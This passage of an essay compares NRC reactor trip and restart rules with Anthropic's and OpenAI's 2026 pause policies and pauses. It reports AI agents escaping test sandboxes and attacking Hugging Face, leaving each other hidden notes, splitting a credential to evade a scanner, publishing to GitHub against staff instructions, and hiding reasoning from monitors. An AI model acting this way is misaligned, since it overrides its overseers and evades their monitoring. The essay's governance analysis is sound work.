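| A. One sensor is not working | Set its channel to signal danger | 6 hours |
| B. Two or more are not working, or the operator has missed the deadline in A | Shut down the reactor | 6 hours |

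A broken pressure sensor puts the operator on a deadline for repairs even if the pressure is normal, because the operator is less able to confirm that it is. Under condition A, the broken sensor counts as a vote to trip the reactor, or shut it down, and one more vote is enough. In older standard wording from the NRC, the time allowed for repairs runs from the initial discovery of the fault, so an operator can't gain time by delaying the paperwork.

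The specifications also require regular tests, because equipment that worked two years ago may not work now. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had to inspect its steam generators every 24 months. It applied to the NRC for a licence amendment to extend one interval past March 8, 2004.

### Salem: a trip that failed twice

On February 25, 1983, the protection system at Salem's Unit 1 signalled for a trip, and neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand after 20 to 30 seconds. Without a trip, pressure could have burst the cooling system and led to a core melt, as the NRC explains in *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. (ATWS, "anticipated transient without scram", is the term for a disturbance in which the automatic trip fails.)

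An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to re-examine a computer printout from February 22, which showed that both breakers had failed then too. The operators had happened to order a manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed that the signal did nothing, and the plant went back into operation with its automatic trip broken.

The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) attributes the failures mainly to wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The protection system had correctly cut the power to the undervoltage attachments, but they had stuck. The company had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them, and its work orders for repairs in January had classified them as unrelated to safety. If each breaker had independently failed once in a hundred trips, both would have failed together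 once in 10,000. Instead, both failed together twice in four days, because both had been neglected in the same way. The manual switch worked because it also operated a second device of a different design on each breaker. The NRC later required automatic trip signals to operate that device too.

Before Salem could restart, the company had to install new attachments, test them repeatedly and retrain its operators to trip the reactor as soon as the instruments showed a demand for a trip, without first working out what was wrong. One company document had allowed an attachment that failed a test to be tested again. The NRC's consultant called this "wholly inappropriate", and the NRC agreed that a single failure should disqualify an attachment, which meant the company could not keep retesting one until it passed. The NRC also checked five of the operators' examination papers and found that only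 one listed all seven emergency steps correctly, so it required more practice. It let some work wait until after the restart, including a test of 2,000 breaker operations.

In July 1983 the agency extended the lessons to all operators in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. Before restarting after any unscheduled shutdown, an operator must fully understand what caused it and how the safety equipment responded. If the second requirement had applied on February 22, it would have exposed the broken breakers.

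An operator can complete this review itself and restart without the NRC's permission. But if the plant has exceeded a safety limit, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to shut it down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence. The plant can't restart until the NRC authorises it, much as a drug company must wait for the FDA to lift a clinical hold.

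### Davis-Besse: two years to restart

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company shut down the Davis-Besse reactor on February 16, 2002, to refuel it. The NRC had ordered operators to report on possible cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, after inspectors found such cracks at another plant. On March 6, employees checking the nozzles found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had corroded a cavity in the lid itself. The leak had not triggered an automatic shutdown because it had not pushed any of the variables that trigger one past its setpoint.

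The NRC sent inspectors and, on March 13, confirmed in a letter that the company had agreed not to restart the reactor without NRC approval. The letter listed six commitments, including finding the root cause and checking the rest of the cooling system for similar damage. The company later said it had failed to notice the corrosion partly because of a "production focus established by management", combined with doing the minimum that regulations required.

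An NRC oversight panel published a restart checklist for Davis-Besse in August 2002 and revised it three times in the following year. The final list, in the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), has 31 items under seven headings. Only six items are listed under equipment. Nine cover programmes such as corrosion management and the accuracy of records sent to the NRC, and others cover management and operator readiness. The NRC gave its reasons for closing each item or cited the inspection report that closed it. The panel also polled NRC staff for concerns and added them to a separate *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), which lists a contact person, the evidence for closure and a date for each issue.

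The NRC did not require a complete explanation of the damage. It found the company's technical account plausible but said uncertainties prevented a definitive conclusion. It accepted this uncertainty because the company was replacing the lid with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. The standard for restarting was "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. An AI developer could likewise show that it has removed a hazard before it can fully explain how the hazard arose.

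On November 23, 2003, the company declared that the plant, its programmes and its staff were ready, apart from a few remaining tasks, and asked for approval. Equipment problems and the findings of two NRC inspection teams delayed the December restart meeting. The NRC treated the company's premature confidence as further evidence that the company could not assess itself adequately. After more inspections, the panel's chairman, John Grobe, recommended approval in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), dated February 26.

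James Caldwell, the NRC's regional administrator, signed the approval on March 8, 2004, 751 days after the shutdown and 106 days after the company said it was ready. The same day, J. E. Dyer, head of the NRC's reactor office, ordered annual assessments by outside organisations for five years and an extra inspection midway through the next operating cycle.

The checklist changed during the shutdown, so FirstEnergy could not have known in August 2002 everything it would have to show. A company can fairly object to that, and a regulator that wanted a plant closed could abuse it. But inspectors kept finding problems that nobody knew about when the panel wrote the first version, and a fixed list would have excluded them. The panel controlled the changes, so the company could not drop an item it was struggling to complete.

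### Changes an operator may make alone

Operators make many small changes to their plants every year. Under *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator may change its plant or procedures without the NRC's approval unless the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four of them cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another covers changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers.

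The last criterion covers the method the operator used to show that the plant was safe. The operator may adjust that method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use. Without this criterion, an operator could keep every published limit but use a more lenient calculation to meet it. An AI developer could similarly keep a trigger of 8 networks out of 40 but make the networks harder to break into.

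For each change it makes without NRC approval, the operator must record why no amendment was needed, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The weak point is that the operator itself judges whether an increase in risk is "minimal", and the NRC may not see the reasoning until long afterwards.

Other changes need a licence amendment, for which the NRC publishes a notice and offers an opportunity for a hearing (NRC, 2006). According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the NRC may amend the licence without prior notice if delay would force a plant to shut down or prevent it from restarting, and the change involves no significant hazard. Under *Issuance of amendment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, such a change must not significantly raise the probability or consequences of a known accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a safety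 margin. The NRC, but not the operator, can therefore relax a rule that is keeping a plant closed.

Operators can also get approval for a method of calculating setpoints and then use it to change the setpoints without a license amendment, much as trial investigators with a spending function can reschedule interim analyses.

### Without measured physics or a licence

Engineers can measure the pressure at which steel gives way and calibrate a gauge against a known standard. *Calculation of Instrument Loop Errors in Special Safety Systems of CANDU Reactors* (Russomanno, Basu and Rennick) describes how staff at the Bruce reactors in Canada compared the error allowances in their safety analysis with the drift of the plants' own instruments. Nobody has measured a comparable relationship between a model's test score and the probability of a catastrophe. The developer with the trigger of 8 networks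 doesn't know whether the danger begins at 9, at 30 or at a skill the test doesn't cover, so a 95 percent margin below that point would be meaningless.

Voting between tests also loses much of its value, because a model may recognise tests and behave well in all of them. Four teams testing that model would then all reach the same wrong conclusion, much as the breakers at Salem failed together. Using different kinds of tests, such as examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers, would help more than adding teams that run the same kind.

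AI developers also have no operating licence to lose. FirstEnergy agreed in writing to wait for the NRC's approval before restarting, and an AI developer could sign a similar agreement with an outside evaluator. But the NRC could also change FirstEnergy's licence by order, as it did on the day it approved the restart. If an AI developer restarted without approval, the evaluator could only publish the fact or sue.

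The features that survive are those that don't depend on knowing where the danger begins. A developer can measure its own delays, for instance, including the time that testers take to report and the time that engineers take to stop a run. It can design the run so that losing the monitoring system also cuts off the model's computing power. It can separate the power to stop from the power to restart, so that a reassuring second reading doesn't cancel a pause. It can also treat a change of test as a change to the rule, and divide the repairs into those it must finish before restarting and those that can follow. An entry modelled on the technical specifications might read:

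> Condition: monitoring of an RL run has failed. Required action: restore it or stop the run. Completion time: one hour from discovery.

A strict clock like this will produce false alarms, because monitoring software fails for harmless reasons. Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations does not require a shutdown that would further reduce the margin of safety. An AI developer would need a similar exception for the systems that monitor models already in use. Still, an auditor can check from the logs when monitoring failed and whether the run stopped within an hour, even if the auditor and the company disagree about how dangerous the model is.

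## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's board approved a version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer contained a promise to pause. The board can change the policy itself, whereas a reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to change its technical specifications. The policy was the first frontier safety framework when it appeared in September 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on it, so removing the promise mattered beyond Anthropic.

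### The clause in versions 1.0 to 2.2

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, each pairing a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the level concerned. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the sentence, which says that the scheme "implies" this commitment. Another early passage, quoted by PC Gamer, says the scheme "implicitly" requires a temporary pause in training. The pause would presumably last until the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic would decide when they were.

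At first, Anthropic had little room to use competition as a reason for loosening its restrictions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, version 1.0 of the policy let the company loosen them only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence.

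Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the main promise but enlarged the exception. If even one other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

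Versions 2.1 and 2.2, in March and May 2025, revised some thresholds and the scope of the security standard. The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, so people who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

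### Recommendations in place of a promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could fully automate the work of large research teams, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that nobody, including groups backed by powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. The developer should also show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, can't get around its controls. Anthropic's own plans for such a model include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and regular assessments of the model's behaviour. The company writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

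Reaching a threshold therefore no longer triggers a pause by itself. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments.

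After readers asked whether it could still pause, Anthropic (2026) clarified in a note on version 3.1 that it can pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Every company has that freedom, and the clarification includes nothing that outsiders can check.

### Appendix A, term by term

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in a policy appendix about competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest version, describes three scenarios.

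| Scenario | What Anthropic must find | What it promises | When a delay may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay work as needed | When it has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
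| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay work as needed | When it judges that it has matched them |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | It promises no delay |

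A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The company would conclude this if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them, or if automation had plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress and further acceleration seemed likely. Outsiders can estimate the rate of progress from public test scores, but only Anthropic can say whether it still needs its researchers. The threshold is also so high that a model could help novices make biological weapons long before it could replace a research department. The first two scenarios would not apply to that model. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections for such a model but doesn't promise to delay it.

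"Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up is hard to obtain, because companies keep some of their best models private. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model, and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A competitor that judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated it. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic has no obligations under the first scenario. Under the FDA's clinical hold rules, by contrast, missing information is a ground for stopping a trial.

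The policy doesn't define a "significant lead" in months, test scores or any other unit. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, considers a three-month lead significant, and stops work while its competitors continue at their usual speed. After three months of delay, its lead is no longer significant and it may resume. If the safety work takes a year, nine months of it remain undone. More generally, if Anthropic leads by L months and the minimum significant lead is S months, the delay can last at most L − S months, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

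To check this, an outside evaluator would need to run the same tests on the best internal models of Anthropic and its competitors, which Anthropic can't arrange alone.

A "strong argument" that risk is contained is a more specific requirement, because the industry recommendations describe what the argument should cover. But the policy acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and it says third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's executives decide. The policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outside readers can't assess its conclusions. The Trust may also request a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements, but they can't block development or deployment.

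Anthropic has voluntarily sought some outside review. METR (2026) assessed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report and published two reviews in May, one of the section as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. METR recommends that readers use the first. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these reviews about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, but a review published months after the report would come too late to settle an immediate decision about whether to stop a training run.

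Only the second scenario requires a delay to last until safety reaches a certain level, although that level is whatever competitors have achieved. The scenario requires evidence about "all" competitors that have a highly capable model or are close to having one, so a single company that keeps its safeguards secret can prevent it from applying.

None of the three scenarios covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which it has a highly capable model and at least one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic could then continue development, but it would have to explain in a Risk Report why it was continuing, what it knew about its competitors and what it had done to promote regulation.

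### The argument for giving up the clause

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The earlier formula for weighing false alarms against missed stops can show how much this matters. Suppose that a pause prevents the harm only with probability r, because a competitor may cause it anyway. Pausing then has the lower expected cost when

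p × r × M > (1 − p) × F.

For the developer that considers a missed stop 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the 1 percent threshold rises to about 9 percent if r is 0.1, and to about 50 percent if r is 0.01. So competition can justify a much less sensitive trigger, but it doesn't justify having none. The value of r also depends on the harm. If Anthropic's model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, r is close to 1, because no competitor was about to cause that break-in.

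Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, objects to the old clause for other reasons. He believes unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea and regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of making them. He also thinks that tying thresholds to fixed safeguards distorted the company's safety work. The next thresholds seemed likely to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to provide it without a pause that could last years. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that models had not reached the thresholds.

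Karnofsky contrasts this with the company's work on jailbreaks, where the policy set a difficult but achievable target and many teams with other priorities helped meet it. He would rather the company publish goals of that kind, along with honest risk assessments that don't trigger severe consequences. He expects that pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money.

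Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the pressure he describes. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Despite concluding that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage.

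Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic removed it just as a model was about to reach it. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls that staff could read early discussions of a similar policy in January 2025, a year before Opus 4.6.

### The argument over a broken promise

Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and accused him of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not claiming that the company would never change them.

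Judging by the text alone, people had good grounds to read version 1.0 as a nearly unconditional promise. By version 2.0 that reading was no longer accurate, but Anthropic kept the unconditional wording in its summary. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression. Thomas thinks much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they should have, and that this showed poor judgement.

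Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the policy later. He objects that people relied on the old promise, that Anthropic benefited from their reliance, and that its next promise will be less credible. Habryka wants the company to write that it is "intending" to do things, not that it is "committed" to them. Mowshowitz also points out that the new text is more permissive than the old exception. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, while the new version allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first.

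As Mowshowitz observes, anger at a broken promise was also the main way the clause could be enforced. No outsider could declare that the trigger had occurred, and no regulator could order a halt, but a company that had promised to pause would look bad if it visibly failed to do so.

Williams and Freund count this reputational harm among the losses. They also think a real pause would have credibly signaled danger, whereas a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment won't get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy presented as a future requirement, is now only a recommendation to the industry.

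However, they value the Risk Reports because these cover models used inside the company and give the reasons for continuing. They also prefer the Roadmap's concrete goals to the old policy's higher safety levels, which Anthropic had never clearly defined. They had always doubted that the company would pause, so losing the clause troubled them less than it troubled others. If Anthropic had kept the clause and then relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to understate its own contribution to the risk. They are moderately favourable overall, though they note that the new system still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

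The August 2026 Risk Report supports their view of what the public gained. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report's disclosure that filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The gap persisted through about nine months in which Version 2.2, with its promise to pause, was in force. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he had been sceptical of these reports and was wrong.

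Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern about losing fixed thresholds. Without a single point that sets off an alarm, danger may rise gradually until people are used to it. Karnofsky would reply that the old thresholds didn't provide such a point either. He says that more than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections against misuse for biological weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was either high or low.

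### The pause of summer 2026

Anthropic did stop some of its work a few months later, although Appendix A did not require it to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, and Anthropic began investigating its own tests. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an outside organisation's environment, with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and a configuration error had given them internet access. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the model was meant to have internet access.

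On August 31, Anthropic described its response to the incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones. It had also paused higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings for a model's training tasks) for several weeks.

Anthropic included training because it suspected that faulty tasks had taught the models to cheat. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real RL environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In later simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the same simulations. This shows that bad environments can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents.

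During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The version used in training needed a modification, because a model that loses rewards whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid detection. By August 31, the work stood as follows:

| Work | State on August 31 | What Anthropic required |
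|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Running again | The classifier, checks of past test records and stronger isolation |
| External cyber evaluations | Running again | A set of practices for testers, including isolation and live monitoring |
| Most RL | Running again | The modified classifier in higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk RL environments | Paused | Manual review of each environment |
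| Other high-risk RL environments | Paused | An updated classifier |

These are restart criteria of a kind, and fairly specific, but the public learned of them only after most of the work had resumed. Anthropic judged for itself that it had met them, while it was still investigating why the models had behaved as they did and before METR's independent review. The rule that the NRC adopted after Salem would have required a full explanation before restart. Anthropic's approach is closer to Davis-Besse, where replacing the damaged part made up for an incomplete explanation. That comparison is generous to Anthropic, since nobody has shown that a classifier removes the fault in the model.

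A freeze earlier in the year had a clearer condition for resuming. In April, after finding that flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could check them, Anthropic stopped changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments, and each of these had to pass a new review before it could return to training. The company found that reviewers still sometimes dismissed genuine problems as false alarms.

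The old clause would probably not have required the summer pause either. Version 2.2 set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a subject under assessment. Version 3.0 dropped that reference. Anthropic paused because its models had already broken into other people's systems, and it later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

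Anthropic's Risk Report, published on August 14, raised the estimated risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

Strictly speaking, this is compatible with what Anthropic disclosed on August 31, because the earlier statement was about what was required, and the pause was voluntary and covered only part of the company's work. The statement also assumed that the safeguards were being followed, but the same report disclosed the eleven-month gap in the biological filters. Because the RL pause had lasted several weeks by August 31, some of Anthropic's training was almost certainly stopped on August 14, when the company told the public that it didn't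 need to pause.

When OpenAI announced a pause on August 18, Axios mistakenly contrasted it with Anthropic, which seemed to be carrying on. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused too. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed the companies' pauses as a first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

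Karnofsky's supporters can fairly say that Anthropic stopped work when it saw a reason to, although no clause required it to. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is hard to judge whether this pause qualifies, because the company's account doesn't give the pause's start date, the number of environments stopped or the amount of training lost.

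## OpenAI's pause of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still required OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that level, and eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in training. The dates suggest that the requirement did not cause the pause.

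### What the clause requires

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a number, so assessors could disagree about whether five compromised systems are "many".

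OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for its automated tests, but exceeding one is only an indication. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint, reviews the scores and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". There is good reason to use judgment, since a score can mislead if the test is flawed or the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI says it has used this discretion cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, but it doesn't promise to keep doing so.

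The clause is weaker on restarting. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording could let the company end the halt by writing a document, before it had built any of the safeguards or controls. Another passage of the Preparedness Framework is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The framework lists security controls for the High level but none for Critical. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting it on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

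The companion document describes the same cyber capability in nearly the same words, as its "Tier 3", but does not require a halt for it. OpenAI designates this document as its official framework under California's Senate Bill 53, which allows the state to fine a company for violating its own framework. The state might therefore struggle to fine OpenAI for ignoring the halt clause.

### Two stops that no clause required

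OpenAI had already paused one model before August. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case, the task instructions asked the model to publish its results on GitHub, a public website, but staff told it to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them where the scanner wouldn't detect it.

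OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Its framework did not require this, because the halt clause depends on a model's capabilities, not its behavior. Under the closest provision, the company will review safeguards that aren't working as expected.

Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One was a failed attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which an outsider might have rated differently.

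A replay is a sensible restart test because it checks whether the safeguards work on failures that have happened. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so passing is weaker evidence that they will work on new ones. OpenAI also cautions that replays don't always reproduce the original behaviour. By July 20, limited access had been back for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time.

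The second stop followed a much worse failure. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

OpenAI responded by immediately stopping all frontier-model inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This must have interrupted much of its reinforcement learning too, since a model in training has to run to attempt its tasks. Models without such tools could continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way of executing code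 "fairly quickly" and then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

Engineers could apply this stop without deciding how dangerous each model was, because they only had to know which tools it had. A written rule could use the same test. But OpenAI's managers chose to stop after the harm occurred, and they didn't publish their criteria for restarting each workload.

### August 7: a clause that may or may not have applied

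OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. The next day it announced stricter security controls and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

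The framework may have required more than this, depending on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. If it does, OpenAI had to halt Astra's development until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had specified them in the list of controls it published that day. The list includes isolated testing environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights, but it doesn't say how strong any of these must be. If "cannot rule out" doesn't count, the clause had not yet applied and the partial pause was voluntary. Since the text allows either reading, nobody outside the company can show whether it complied.

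The August 7 announcement did not mention a pause in RL training. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18, in the past tense and without dates. If the pause was over by then, as the wording implies, it began no later than August 4, at least two days before the conclusion about Astra. Other evidence supports this timing. At the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, an OpenAI employee said the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and served to harden its training systems.

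The company's other explanations are less specific. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Under that standard, managers have a reason to stop whenever they are worried, but outsiders cannot tell when such worry is warranted.

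On August 18 the pause affected OpenAI's work unevenly:

| Work | State on August 18 | What OpenAI required |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the latest models intended for release | Apparently running again after two weeks | Hardened training environments, attacks by its own testers and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | On hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations, to check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
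| Astra and cyber research | Partly running, with many workloads paused | A move to environments that meet the strictest security standard |
| Other research and customer products | Running | No new condition announced |

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and no fixed length of delay is required. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but told Axios that its length and robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify internally. Under Toner's standard, someone has to decide how much time is enough, and OpenAI made that decision itself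 in August.

### The largest run restarts before the designation

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on August 28. The public learned of this on September 1 from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which says the company first put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The company had promised to gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but it did not say what the smaller runs had shown or what result would have kept the large run on hold.

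OpenAI did publish some evidence about Astra itself. In one experiment, researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement on a highly relevant test. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests, which the announcement omits. By the 3/n rule used earlier for clean test records, zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. The restarted run was also meant to train future versions of Astra, and further RL can change a model's behaviour, so a result for the existing model is only a starting point for judging its successor.

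Six days after the restart, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also sometimes evaded the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that it mostly found this by telling the model to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified restarting, so an outside reviewer would have needed these results by August 28.

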